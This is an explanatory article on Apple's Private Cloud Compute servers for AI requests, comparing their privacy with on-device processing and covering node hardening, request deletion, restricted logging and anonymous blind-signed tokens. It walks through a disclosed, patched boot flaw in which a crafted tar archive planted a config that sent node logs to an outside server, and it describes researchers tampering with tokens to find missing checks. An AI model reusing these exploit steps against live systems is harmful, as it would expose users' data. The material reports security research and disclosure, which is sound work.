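# Apple Private Cloud Compute and whether cloud AI can be as private as on-device AI

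## Why a phone sends AI requests to a server, and what equal privacy would require

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system of servers for answering AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. Apple announced it in June 2024 along with Apple Intelligence, its name for the generative features in its operating systems, such as rewriting text, summarizing notifications and creating images. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it, to prevent Apple staff from reading it, and to let a device check a server's software before sending anything. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that part of the system would run in Google's data centers.

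Most AI services ask customers to trust a privacy policy, but Apple set itself a harder test. *Private Cloud Compute*, the technical post that accompanied Apple's 2024 announcement, says the system extends the security and privacy of Apple devices into the cloud. The natural comparison is therefore with a phone that never sends the request.

### What fits on a phone

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the processor has to read through them again to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). The parameters therefore need to fit in the phone's working memory, alongside everything else the phone is running. Three billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes. Apple (2025) compressed a model of roughly that size to 2 bits per parameter, or under 1 gigabyte. This lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic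 subjects, from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple's server model of the same year, with milder compression, scored 79.2. MMLU is an old test and a poor proxy for questions about someone's own life, but the 15-point gap gives some idea of what a user gives up by staying on the device.

Other manufacturers face the same limit. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola handle models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Apple has since partly worked around this limit. The most capable on-device model it introduced in 2026 has 20 billion parameters, but the phone stores them in flash memory and loads only some of them into working memory for each prompt. Flash is too slow for swapping parameters at every token, so the phone still computes with only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The model also needs Apple's best chips.

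The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), points to phones' limited processing power and battery life as well as their limited memory. He notes that even a top-end iPhone typically waits until it is plugged in at night to process photos. Many people own much cheaper phones that can do far less.

Apple says the small model is for summarizing, picking names and dates out of text, polishing drafts and holding short dialogues. It is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and Apple has told developers it is not designed for advanced reasoning either. For tasks that need more reasoning or a larger context (the amount of text a model can consider at once), Apple recommends PCC or another provider's server in its current developer documentation, *Foundation Models*.

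### One question and two conflicting rules

Escalation means sending a request from the model on the device to a larger model on a server. Software that can escalate needs a rule for when to do it, and two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same request.

Suppose a user asks her phone whether it is safe to double her dose of a prescribed sedative. The assistant can search her private notes and messages. She has logged her doses in the notes, along with her bad nights and how much alcohol she drank on those nights. Months ago, she mentioned in a message to her sister an opioid painkiller for her back, which she still takes.

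This request is highly sensitive because it involves her mental health, drinking and prescriptions. A confident "yes" from the assistant could also kill her, because sedatives can slow breathing, and alcohol and opioids make that worse. To answer well, the assistant must find two facts in months of text and understand what they mean in combination with the drug. That takes a long context, medical knowledge and some reasoning, which are roughly the capabilities Apple's small model was never meant to have.

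Privacy-driven routing chooses where to process a request by how sensitive its content is, and keeps sensitive content on the device. Under that rule her question stays on the phone, with the model more likely to miss the painkiller. Safety-driven routing chooses by how much harm a bad answer could do, and sends risky requests to a stronger model. Under that rule her question goes to a server, and the relevant notes and messages go with it. (The rule assumes that the stronger model really does answer such questions more safely, which is a matter for evidence.)

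The two rules conflict only because sending data to a server normally exposes it. If a server could be as private as the phone, the main reason for keeping her question on the phone would disappear.

### Why messaging encryption does not carry over

Apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage already let people send private text through a company's servers without the company reading it. They use public-key encryption. Each recipient has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a mathematically linked private key, which never leaves the recipient's device and is the only key that can unscramble the message. Encryption is end-to-end when the sender's phone scrambles a message for the recipient's phone and nobody in between can unscramble it.

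The same technique does not protect a question to an AI model. In Green's account, no server needed to process the data in the messaging and backup systems of the past decade. The company's machines only stored it or passed it along. But a server that answers a question has to do arithmetic on the question's words, so it must be able to unscramble them. In Apple's words, powerful data-center hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request and accompanying personal data".

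Apple encrypts each request all the way from the phone to a particular PCC node, a server that can decrypt and answer requests. But the node holds the private key, so one "end" of the encryption is in a data center. This is easy to miss. *PCC* (2024), a commentary that the security firm Trail of Bits published within days of the announcement, describes initially misreading Apple's opening remarks as news that the company had achieved end-to-end encryption for machine learning, which would have been a bigger advance.

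Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but the process is slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a small open model, took 25.3 seconds to read an encrypted 128-token prompt on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips. Writing the reply takes even longer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a little under 100 seconds per token for the same model, so a 100-token reply would take more than two hours.

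Another cryptographic approach, multi-party computation, splits the work between machines so that none of them sees the whole input. Yu and colleagues note that it requires either heavy communication or a third party that everyone must trust not to collude, and that it adds computation on the user's own device.

That leaves trusted hardware, meaning a server built so that it can read a request but its owner cannot. *AI Assistants*, a post from New York University's DeTaIL lab, describes such hardware as already practical for large, state-of-the-art models. But it gives a weaker assurance than end-to-end encryption, which leaves a careless or dishonest operator with nothing readable to leak. A flaw in the trusted hardware's chip or software may expose everything the server is processing. Green calls PCC a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption for this reason, and because it gathers a lot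 of valuable data in one place. He still considers it much better than services whose employees can presumably log in to the machines that handle customers' prompts, and both judgments seem right.

### Apple's statement of the problem

In its 2024 post, Apple described the problems with ordinary cloud AI before proposing its own system.

Nobody outside a company can verify a promise such as "we do not log your prompts", and the company may struggle to keep it even if it intends to. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming traffic across servers, which might record thousands of requests wholesale while engineers are troubleshooting. Publishing the source code would not let users verify the promise, because a phone has no widely available way to confirm that the server it has reached is running the published version. During an outage, administrators can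 usually open a remote session that gives them sweeping powers over a live server, and one of them might accidentally copy user data while trying to fix it. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access.

Apple contrasts this with its own devices, arguing that researchers can inspect their hardware and software and that Apple keeps no special access to them. The contrast depends on a few technologies that PCC uses throughout its design.

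A hash is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so comparing the hashes of two operating systems is a reliable way to check whether they are identical. A hash that identifies the software a machine has loaded is called a measurement.

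The holder of a private key can also use it to sign a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that the file has not changed since. Secure Boot uses such signatures when a device starts. Fixed code in the chip checks Apple's signature on the first piece of software before running it, that piece checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If a signature is wrong, the software does not load. These checks establish that Apple approved the software, but not that it is harmless or free of bugs.

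The Secure Enclave is an isolated processor inside Apple's chips that protects encryption keys. The rest of the system can use keys through it but cannot read or copy the most sensitive ones. According to Apple (2024), the enclave protects keys in a PCC server just as it does on an iPhone.

From this starting point Apple derived five requirements for PCC:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
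2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits, rather than company policy, must hold every promise in place.
3. No privileged runtime access: no staff interface may bypass the protections, even during a serious outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user's data without attacking the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check the guarantees and confirm that the running software is the software they inspected.

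Apple kept the same five when it extended PCC to Google's data centers.

The five requirements are demanding, and Trail of Bits singled out one of them, non-targetability, as an idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before. But all five concern a request that is already on its way to a server. They don't cover whether the request should have left the phone or who made that choice.

### What to compare a server with

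A fair comparison between PCC and a phone has to include those omissions, and six questions are enough to make it. On-device processing does well on most of them, though not as well as people tend to assume.

1. Who can read the data? On a phone, whoever can unlock it, plus any app that the user has given access. Apple says it has no way in, and cites the encryption of files on an iPhone, which prevents the company from disabling or guessing the passcode. The user may still have to surrender the device itself, for instance in a lawsuit.

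2. What does the system keep? Whatever the phone or the app saves. Apple's framework for developers maintains a transcript of each session with a model, and an app could store the sedative exchange indefinitely. What on-device processing gives the user is control over the copy. It does not guarantee that no copy exists, and a server that truly deleted every request would keep less than many phones do.

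3. Can an attacker single out one user? Yes. A jealous partner or a spyware operator can go after one particular phone. The protection lies in the scattering of the data: as Apple notes, information that exists only on people's devices offers no central point of attack, so breaking into one phone yields one person's secrets. A data center has the reverse problem, since one successful attack there might reach a great many people.

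4. Who can check the claims? Independent researchers can take an iPhone apart and study its software, and everyone else relies on them. The phone is not fully open to inspection, however. When Apple promised to publish PCC's boot software and Secure Enclave firmware in readable form, it described this as a first for any of its platforms, so in that respect researchers were to get more from the server than from the phone.

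5. Who decides where the data goes? If the phone cannot escalate, nobody has to decide. Once it can, the power belongs to whoever writes the rule, which might be Apple, the developer of an app or the user. The woman with the sedative may never learn that her phone faced a choice.

6. Does the data leave the device at all? No, and here a server cannot draw level however good its engineering, because receiving the data is the whole point of it. The phone's advantage is easy to overstate all the same. Processing a note on the device creates no new copy elsewhere, but it does nothing about the old ones, and if she backs up her notes to a cloud service, a copy is already sitting on somebody's server.

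## How the server is built to delete requests and shut out its operators

Suppose a PCC node has received the woman's question about her sedative, along with the relevant notes and messages. The node has decrypted them, and until it sends back the answer, readable text about her drinking and prescriptions is in the memory of a computer that Apple owns.

Apple built some of the protections for that interval into the chip, where a mistake in the AI software cannot undo them. Others are weaker because they work only if the software does what its programmers intended. The deletion of her question relies mostly on these weaker protections.

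### What a node can run

The obvious way to keep her question is to run a program on the node that copies it, so Apple first restricts which programs the node can run. The node uses Apple's own chips, including a Secure Enclave, and runs an operating system that Apple cut down from iOS and macOS to little more than what a language model needs.

Secure Boot checks this software while the machine starts. From then on, the node runs only programs whose hashes are on a list called the trust cache. Apple also uses trust caches on Macs, to tie programs to one version of macOS so that an attacker can't bring back an old program that Apple once signed and that has a known bug. On a PCC node, Apple signs the list, approves it for that particular machine, and has the Secure Enclave load it so that nobody can add to it afterwards. Similar checks cover the model's files, so nobody can quietly swap its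 parameters.

PCC nodes cannot generate new machine code as they run. Many AI servers do this, using a technique called just-in-time compilation, because it speeds up programs written in Python. JAX, the toolkit on which Apple based its AXLearn framework, uses it heavily. Trail of Bits describes just-in-time compilers as a steady source of flaws that let attackers run their own code. PCC nodes don't need one because Apple wrote the serving software in Swift, which is compiled in advance.

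Trail of Bits had built an attack that loads a malicious library through ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running models, and another, Sleepy Pickle, that swaps a model's parameters while a Python program is loading it. Its researchers concluded that compiled Swift and signed code should prevent such attacks on PCC.

These protections still depend on the chip and the lowest layers of the operating system having no exploitable bugs, and Apple does not assume that they have none. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a post from October 2024, lists a reward of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a node with any permissions the attacker chooses. Apple has kept a reward of that size in its later bounty rules.

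An attacker could also tamper with the server's hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating its tamper switch. In the data center, several Apple teams check the server again while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the server a certificate only after these checks, and phones won't send anything to a server that lacks one.

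This part of the protection depends on people following procedures. Apple (2026) published an audit in which a member firm of Ernst & Young examined the controls over PCC's provisioning system for the year to April 2026. The audit covers how servers enter service, so it is not evidence that they delete requests.

Even with these checks, Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a node might extract the data it is processing at that moment. Apple tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose data that is by controlling how requests reach the nodes.

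### From decryption to deletion

A request consists of the prompt, the name of the model to use and some settings. The phone encrypts the request so that only a few chosen nodes can read it, and each node's Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the decryption key to another machine.

The first program to handle the decrypted request is especially exposed, since an attacker can send a malformed request to trigger a bug in it. Apple therefore runs it in its own address space, which is memory kept separate from that of other programs. An attacker who took over the first program would still have to break into another one to reach the requests that the model is answering.

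Apple also wrote the programs that control inference (running a model to get an answer) in Swift because the language is memory-safe, meaning it stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory meant for it. Such errors cause many serious security flaws. Sandboxing limits the files and services that each program can use. Pointer authentication, a feature of Apple's chips, attaches a cryptographic check to memory addresses, which makes it harder for an attacker to hijack a program by altering an address.

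The model then processes the prompt and generates the answer. This does not change its parameters, so the model itself retains nothing of her question. But training does change a model's parameters, and Trail of Bits pointed out that models retain traces of their training data, so PCC could not be stateless if Apple trained models there on users' requests. Apple says PCC uses the data only to do what the user asked, which seems to rule out such training.

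The inference program deletes the user's data once the answer is complete. Apple added two safeguards in case the program misses something. First, the node periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, which limits how long a forgotten copy can stay in memory. Second, the node encrypts its data volume, the part of its storage that programs can write to, with random keys that are never saved. The Secure Enclave creates new keys at every reboot, so no one, including Apple, can read what programs wrote before the reboot.

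Of these three steps, only the storage step holds regardless of what the AI software does. Apple's 2024 post calls that step an enforceable guarantee but does not use the term for the deletion at the end of each request. Apple's later *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* describes deletion in stronger terms, saying that Apple designed the node to "enforce" that request data "is not retained once request processing is complete", according to a copy of the guide's contents page on the website ConductAtlas.

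But a bug in the program that carries out that deletion could leave a copy of her question behind. A copy in memory could last until the next recycling, and one in a temporary file until the next reboot. Apple's post gives no interval for either.

### GPU memory and LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits wrote its 2024 review from Apple's announcement alone, before any code was available. It called the design's conventional security excellent and said Apple's effort went beyond that of most other cloud AI services. Its main technical reservation was about the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of a model's arithmetic.

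Apple's claim of memory safety covers the Swift programs that control inference. Trail of Bits expected the GPU code to use Metal, Apple's system for programming its graphics chips, which does not enforce memory safety. A memory-safe control program could therefore pass a user's question to GPU code with weaker protection.

Trail of Bits had disclosed an example of the danger, called LeftoverLocals, earlier that year. A GPU has a small, fast local memory where programs keep intermediate results. On affected chips, one program could read what another had left there, so an attacker sharing a GPU with someone else's language model could reconstruct the model's answers. The flaw affected some Apple chips but not Nvidia's, and Apple's M2 was still vulnerable when Trail of Bits reviewed PCC in June 2024. The firm expected Apple's GPUs to have other flaws that other manufacturers had already fixed,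 because researchers had tested Apple's GPUs less in AI work.

It is unclear how much LeftoverLocals threatened PCC. Apple's announcement doesn't name the model of the node's processor, describing it only as custom Apple silicon. The attacker must also run a program on the node, which the trust cache is meant to prevent. Trail of Bits added that an attacker would have trouble getting onto the same machine as a chosen victim. Still, the flaw exposes a gap in the idea of stateless computation, because the chip may still hold fragments of a request after a program deletes every copy it knows about.

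### Keeping administrators out

PCC nodes have no remote shell, which administrators use to run commands on ordinary servers, and no interactive debugger, which can pause a program and inspect its memory. Nobody can turn on Developer Mode, the setting that allows development software on Apple's devices.

The trust cache alone would stop an administrator from installing a new program. Apple also left out the shell because open-ended access is dangerous even without new code. The drawback is that when a node crashes, nobody can log in to see what it was doing.

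Engineers still need some information, which they normally get from logs, the records programs keep of their own activity. But logs can accidentally capture private text, as in Apple's example of the load balancer.

PCC has no general-purpose logging. Apple's developers must specify in advance what a log entry will contain, such as a duration or an error code, and only entries in those approved formats can leave the node. Several layers of review are supposed to catch any format that would let user data through.

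This makes accidental leaks less likely, but the protection depends on which fields Apple approves. Trail of Bits said that outsiders could not fully judge the system without a list of those fields. It also said that sparse logs could hurt users, because Apple might not notice that their requests had changed and that the model was handling them worse.

In October 2024, Apple released source code for several PCC components under a limited-use license. One of them, splunkloggingd, filters the logs leaving a node. Apple also released the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), a set of tools that runs the node's software on a Mac. This let researchers attack the logging system, and one found a way to redirect it.

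### The boot flaw of 2026

Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000 for the discovery, which he announced in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a node starts. It has root privileges, meaning complete control of the system, and it downloads and installs the other software the node needs. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes the attack, which went roughly like this:

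1. To decide how to unpack a downloaded file, darwin-init looked only at its first four bytes. If the file was a tar archive, a common format for bundling files, those bytes matched none of Apple's formats and darwin-init used a general-purpose unpacker.
2. The unpacker did not properly check the names of the files inside. In a file name, "../" means "go up one folder", so a name with several of these could place a file almost anywhere on the data volume.
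3. Selmanaj put a valid software package in the same archive as his planted files. Without one, the installation would have failed and the node would not have finished starting.
4. One planted file contained settings for splunkloggingd, which starts when it finds such a file. These settings told it to send the node's logs to a server that Selmanaj controlled.

After installing software, the node restarts its ordinary programs but not the whole machine. The planted files survived this restart because the storage keys change only when the Secure Enclave reboots.

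Selmanaj then sent test requests. In the logs he could see which app had sent each one, what type of task it was, how many tokens the prompt and answer contained, and how long the model took. Comments in Apple's published code reportedly mark some of this information as unsuitable for public logs. According to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, he never read the content of a request. Someone reading the logs for the sedative question would have learned that an app had sent a very long prompt, but not what it was about.

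The trust cache controls which programs a node runs, and the flaw got around it by changing what an approved program did. No unapproved program ran, because darwin-init and splunkloggingd were both Apple's signed software and the planted file held only settings. A phone would not have detected the tampering, because the tampered node and a clean one gave identical results when Selmanaj checked their attestations, the signed statements of what software a machine is running.

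Apple says in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information. That presumably means someone who could interfere with what a node downloads as it starts, such as a data-center insider or an intruder with an insider's credentials. The ban on privileged access is supposed to stop such people. The payment equals the maximum that Apple advertised in 2024 for exposing sensitive user information from that position.

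Selmanaj tested the attack only in the VRE, so he did not show that anyone could have delivered such an archive to a live server. But the bug was not limited to the research tools. Apple says that ordinary programs run identically in the VRE and on a real node, and it fixed darwin-init in PCC release 5E290.3.

Apple has also rewarded the discovery of a flaw in the credentials that devices use to access PCC. According to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026), attackers could steal these credentials from one Mac and use them on another. The flaw was on the user's computer and did not expose requests inside a node.

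### Is "deleted" still a promise?

The woman cannot watch the node delete her question. Apple designed the chip, wrote the software, signed the list of permitted programs and, for the nodes described here, runs the data center. If Apple signed a version of the inference program that kept a copy of every prompt, the node would run it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative on widely available hardware, calls PCC's guarantees questionable because the company that operates the system also designed the chip everybody has to trust.

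Apple says it could not make such a change in secret. A phone sends requests only to nodes that can prove they are running software from a public list, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to examine. Any code that kept prompts would therefore be in the published software. Apple is still making a promise, but it is more specific than "we do not log your prompts", and anyone who suspects it is false can examine the software.

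This design protects against much of what can go wrong at an ordinary AI company. Engineers have no command for displaying a prompt, and to add one they would have to get it into a signed release. If someone unplugs a server and takes it, nobody can decrypt its storage after it reboots.

Publishing the software is a weaker safeguard against honest mistakes, because it helps only if a capable person reads it. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled programs, which are much harder to study than source code. The process can work, since Selmanaj found the flaw with Apple's tools and Apple fixed it, but Apple's own reviews had missed it.

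Whether the server protects users from a dishonest Apple depends on the chip. Trail of Bits warned that outsiders might be unable to reverse-engineer Apple's custom AI hardware, so they may have to trust Apple's account of how the processor behaves.

An iPhone owner already has to trust Apple in much the same way, because Apple also designs the phone's chip and signs its operating system. *OpenPcc*'s objection therefore applies partly to iPhones too. But she has the phone, so Apple would have to get into it from outside to read her notes. When she uses Private Cloud Compute, her notes go to a machine in Apple's possession, so Apple already has them if the protections there fail.

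## How the system hides who sent a request, and what researchers found in its tokens

If someone breaks into a PCC node, the danger to the woman with the sedative depends on whether the intruder can get her request sent to that node and can tell that it is hers. Apple's non-targetability requirement is meant to prevent both.

In an ordinary cloud service, as Apple describes it, every server holds credentials for the entire user database, so an attacker who breaks into one server can look up anyone, including people who aren't using the service at the time. PCC has no such database, so an attacker has to catch a request while a node is answering it. Apple also tries to ensure that nobody can steer a particular person's request to a particular node.

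The simplest way to do this would be to ask nothing about the sender. But PCC is free to use and expensive to run, so Apple has to turn away devices that aren't entitled to it and limit the heaviest users. Other services do this with a login, which attaches a name to every request. Apple uses two kinds of anonymous token instead. (These tokens are digital credentials and have nothing to do with the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.)

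### The path of a request

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, lay out the sequence, which for the sedative question would go like this:

1. The woman's phone contacts Apple's Identity Service, which checks that she and her device may use PCC.
2. The Identity Service issues a Token Granting Token (TGT), a longer-lived credential showing that the device is eligible. Each TGT belongs to one user on one device.
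3. The phone presents the TGT to a separate Apple service, the Token Granting Service, and gets back a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). Each OTT is supposed to pay for a single request.
4. The phone encrypts her question together with the TGT, so that only a few nodes can read them. It attaches an OTT outside this encrypted part.
5. The phone sends the package through an Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) relay, a server run by a third party that hides the sender's network address and cannot read the message.
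6. Apple's PCC Gateway checks the OTT and passes the package to a node.
7. The node decrypts the question, checks the TGT and answers.

Most requests start at the fourth step, because the phone stores its tokens. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac's target reserve is about 50 OTTs. The OTTs expired after about 12 hours, while a TGT lasted at least several days.

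The relay hides the phone's network address, which can point to a household or an office. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among the companies that run relays for Apple. The phone uses a relay for every step except contacting the Identity Service, which has to identify the user. A second layer of encryption around the whole package prevents the relay from reading the OTT.

Each party therefore handles a different part of the information:

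| Party | What it receives | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service (Apple) | Who is asking, from which device and network address | The finished TGT and every request |
| OHTTP relay (outside company) | The network address, and the time and size of each message | The tokens and the question |
| Token Granting Service (Apple) | The TGT | The user's name and address, and the finished OTTs |
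| PCC Gateway (Apple) | The OTT and some routing information, such as which model to use | The user's name and address, and the question |
| PCC node | The question, the notes and messages, and the TGT | The user's account and network address |

### How to sign a token without reading it

The Identity Service knows who it is issuing a TGT to, so Apple uses blind signatures to prevent it from recording the token's serial number and recognizing it later. Making a blind signature is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, where the signature goes through to the document inside without the signer reading it. *RFC 9474*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies the kind Apple uses and traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who introduced it for untraceable payments.

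In RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d. All the arithmetic is "mod n", which means dividing by n and keeping only the remainder. To sign a message m, the signer computes s = mᵈ mod n. Anyone can check the signature by computing sᵉ mod n, which gives back m because the signer chose d so that raising a number to the powers e and d, in either order, returns the original number.

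To get a blind signature, the phone first multiplies the message by a disguise. It picks a secret random number r, called the blinding factor, and sends the server m × rᵉ mod n. The server signs this as usual and gets

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r mod n.

The phone divides by r and is left with mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m.

As an example with small numbers, suppose n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the phone chooses the message 5 and the blinding factor 2.

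1. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40. Dividing by 33 leaves 7, so it sends 7.
2. The server computes 7⁷ = 823,543. Dividing by 33 leaves 28, so it returns 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by 2 and gets the signature, 14.
4. Anyone can check the signature: 14³ = 2,744, and dividing by 33 leaves 5, the original message.

The server handled the numbers 7 and 28, but the finished token contains 5 and 14, and the server's records don't help it connect the two pairs. If the phone had chosen the message 8 and the blinding factor 14, the server would still have received 7, and practically every other message also has a blinding factor that would produce 7. Denis and colleagues say that the server learns nothing about the message.

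Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. In practice, the message is also a longer string that includes a nonce, a number that makes each token unique.

The mathematics hides a user's identity only if many devices share each signing key and the nonce reveals nothing about the user's device. Sharing is necessary because a token identifies the key that signed it, so a key reserved for one user would identify that user. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the nonce in a TGT might come from device information, but they did not establish this, and elsewhere in their paper they describe it as random.

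If the phone showed the gateway the same TGT every time, the gateway could tell which requests came from the same device. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added OTTs to prevent this. The phone sends a different OTT with each request, and Apple also signs OTTs blindly, so the Token Granting Service cannot recognize the ones it issued.

Apple can still limit heavy use by counting how many OTTs it issues for each TGT. Dittmar and colleagues found that one TGT allowed about 1,000 requests a day. They also triggered a further check with only 400 consecutive requests a day. This check sometimes disabled a TGT for one to two months, so Apple can cut off a device without knowing whose it is.

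### Who would have to collude

Apple runs both the Identity Service, which has the woman's identity, and the node, which has her readable question and her TGT. But even if Apple compared all its records, the tokens would not connect her name with her question, because the Identity Service never received the finished TGT.

Someone could also trace her request through her network address. The relay receives a message of a certain size from her address, and Apple's gateway receives one of the same size a moment later. If the two operators compared records, they could work out which encrypted request was hers. To read it, they would still need a node that leaked the text. They could match the address to her name through the Identity Service, which her phone contacts directly.

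Identifying her this way would therefore require the relay operator, Apple's gateway and a compromised node. The first two are the weaker part of that defense. As Dittmar and colleagues note, privacy holds only while Apple and the relay operator do not exchange address information, and there is no mathematical barrier to their doing so. A government with power over both companies might be able to demand their records, if they had kept any.

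Timing might also give Apple clues about who sent a request, without the relay's help. If a phone collects a new TGT and uses it seconds later, Apple could guess that the two events belong together. But PCC serves hundreds of millions of people, so many phones are probably doing the same thing at any moment.

### Encrypting to a few nodes

Because requests are anonymous, the machines that route them can't pick out the woman's request. Apple also limits how many nodes could read it. Before sending a request, the phone asks a load balancer for nodes and receives a short list of those most likely to be ready. It encrypts the request only for those nodes. Apple calls this combination of anonymous routing and short lists target diffusion.

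Suppose, hypothetically, that PCC had 1,000 nodes, an attacker controlled one of them, and each phone encrypted its request to 10 nodes chosen at random. The attacker's node would have a 1% chance of being able to decrypt a given request, compared with 100% if phones encrypted to every node. It would have only about a 0.1% chance of receiving the request, because normally only one of the ten nodes handles it. To decrypt the full 1% of requests, the attacker would have to intercept traffic meant for other nodes.

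A jealous partner or a foreign intelligence service targeting her would therefore have to compromise a large part of the system to be confident of reading her question about the sedative. With ten compromised nodes instead of one, the chance that at least one could decrypt it would still be slightly under 10%.

The odds are much worse for users as a group. If the system handled a million requests a day, the single bad node could decrypt about 10,000 of them and would normally receive about 1,000. That would be enough for a blackmailer who doesn't care whose secrets he gets. Each person's risk also grows with use. If the woman sent 100 requests, there would be a 63% chance that the bad node could decrypt at least one. Target diffusion makes it hard for an attacker to choose a victim, but someone's data is still exposed for as long as the node stays compromised.

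The attacker could also search for her name in whatever the node decrypts. This would be a kind of targeting, but it would reach only the small, random share of her requests that the node could read.

The calculation assumes that the load balancer chooses fairly. An attacker who controlled it could put the bad node on everybody's list, but could not target the woman alone without also compromising the relay. Apple says outsiders could detect such favoritism by statistically auditing the load balancer's choices. Trail of Bits argued that an attacker with that much control should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors measured traffic on the network itself. A compromised node might also attract more than its share of requests by always appearing idle, since Apple's load balancer favors nodes that are ready.

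Trail of Bits also raised the possibility of side channels, which are indirect leaks, such as small differences in timing, that might give the load balancer information about who sent a request. The firm thought only a government could afford to exploit them together with the load balancer.

### What the tests of the tokens found

Apple publishes the source code for only part of the system. To find out what devices do, Dittmar and colleagues, from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, reverse-engineered the PCC software on a Mac and then confirmed their findings on a research iPhone. They presented the results at WiSec, a security conference, in June 2026.

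The researchers' main finding was that the devices follow the published protocol, which favors Apple. They then altered the tokens on their own devices to see which ones PCC would accept. It rejected expired OTTs, as it should, but several other results did not match Apple's documentation or the usual design of such tokens.

**A salt connects each OTT to its TGT.** In Privacy Pass, the standard Apple based its tokens on, the nonce is random. Apple instead computes an OTT's nonce by hashing the TGT with a salt, an extra value that the phone stores with the OTT. The nonce still looks random to the gateway. But anyone who has the TGT, the salt and the OTT can repeat the calculation to confirm that they belong together, and can then tell which requests came from the same device.

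Dittmar and colleagues say this could seriously harm privacy if the wrong party got all three. According to their analysis, only the node that processes the request gets all three, so an outsider gains nothing.

The salt may matter less than the TGT, because a node that receives the salt also receives the TGT, which is enough by itself to show that two requests came from the same device. The security vendor IronCore Labs wrote that PCC requests contain no user identifiers, encrypted or not. The requests contain no names or account numbers, but the TGT works like a pseudonym that lasts for days. If the woman asked about a parcel for her street on Monday and about her sedative on Thursday, a dishonest operator who could read both requests could tell that they came from the same person. An attacker who controlled only one node would seldom receive both.

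Dittmar and colleagues found no sign that PCC links requests to one another, since its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is only weak evidence, because a server could record a link without letting it affect any answer.

**PCC did not check that an OTT came from the accompanying TGT.** Apple wrote in its documentation that PCC verifies "that the OTT was derived from the TGT". The researchers replaced the TGT on one Mac with one from another Mac, then did the same with the OTTs, and PCC answered both times. This mostly harms Apple, because someone who steals a few OTTs can use them with any TGT but learns nothing about the person they came from.

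**The researchers could use the same OTT between two and five times before PCC refused it.** To prevent reuse completely, the gateway needs an up-to-date record of every spent token that has not yet expired. A delay in sharing that record between machines would produce this pattern, though the researchers did not establish the cause. Apple ends up serving a few requests it should have refused. Users face hardly any risk, because a normal phone doesn't reuse its OTTs. If one did, the gateway could tell that the same device had sent both requests.

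**PCC accepted requests whose TGT lacked a valid signature.** A request failed when the researchers replaced the entire TGT with zeros, but succeeded when they blanked only the token type, the nonce and the signature. Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in Apple's published code. The node checks the signature, but a failed check stops the request only if a setting is turned on, and that setting is off by default.

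An intruder can't get into PCC this way because they still need a valid OTT. The weakness would matter more if Apple began using the TGT to block abusers, which it says it may do.

In this test, the node answered without the nonce and the signature, which distinguish one TGT from another. Each request therefore currently carries a pseudonym that the node does not need in order to answer. Apple includes it for possible future use, but leaving it out until then would make requests harder to link to one another.

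**One device could collect several TGTs.** The researchers obtained six in a row from the same account and device before Apple's limit stopped them. Each TGT has its own daily quota, so collecting several weakens the quota's effect. The researchers used more than 60 TGTs to send PCC over 40,000 requests to test its model, according to Dittmar and colleagues' conference slides. Again, this harms Apple rather than other users' privacy.

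The researchers reported everything to Apple before publishing. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. That is defensible for the findings that only waste some of Apple's computing time, but harder to defend for the TGT, where the risk falls on users. Documentation is also limited evidence of how the system behaves. Apple had described a check that its live service was not performing, and outsiders discovered this only by testing the service.

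### Stolen tokens

Apple reacted more strongly to the flaw that let attackers reuse one Mac's tokens on another. Zhou and colleagues at Ohio State University found that this was possible because tokens were not linked to the device that received them. Malicious software could take the tokens from a victim's Mac if the user approved a request for access.

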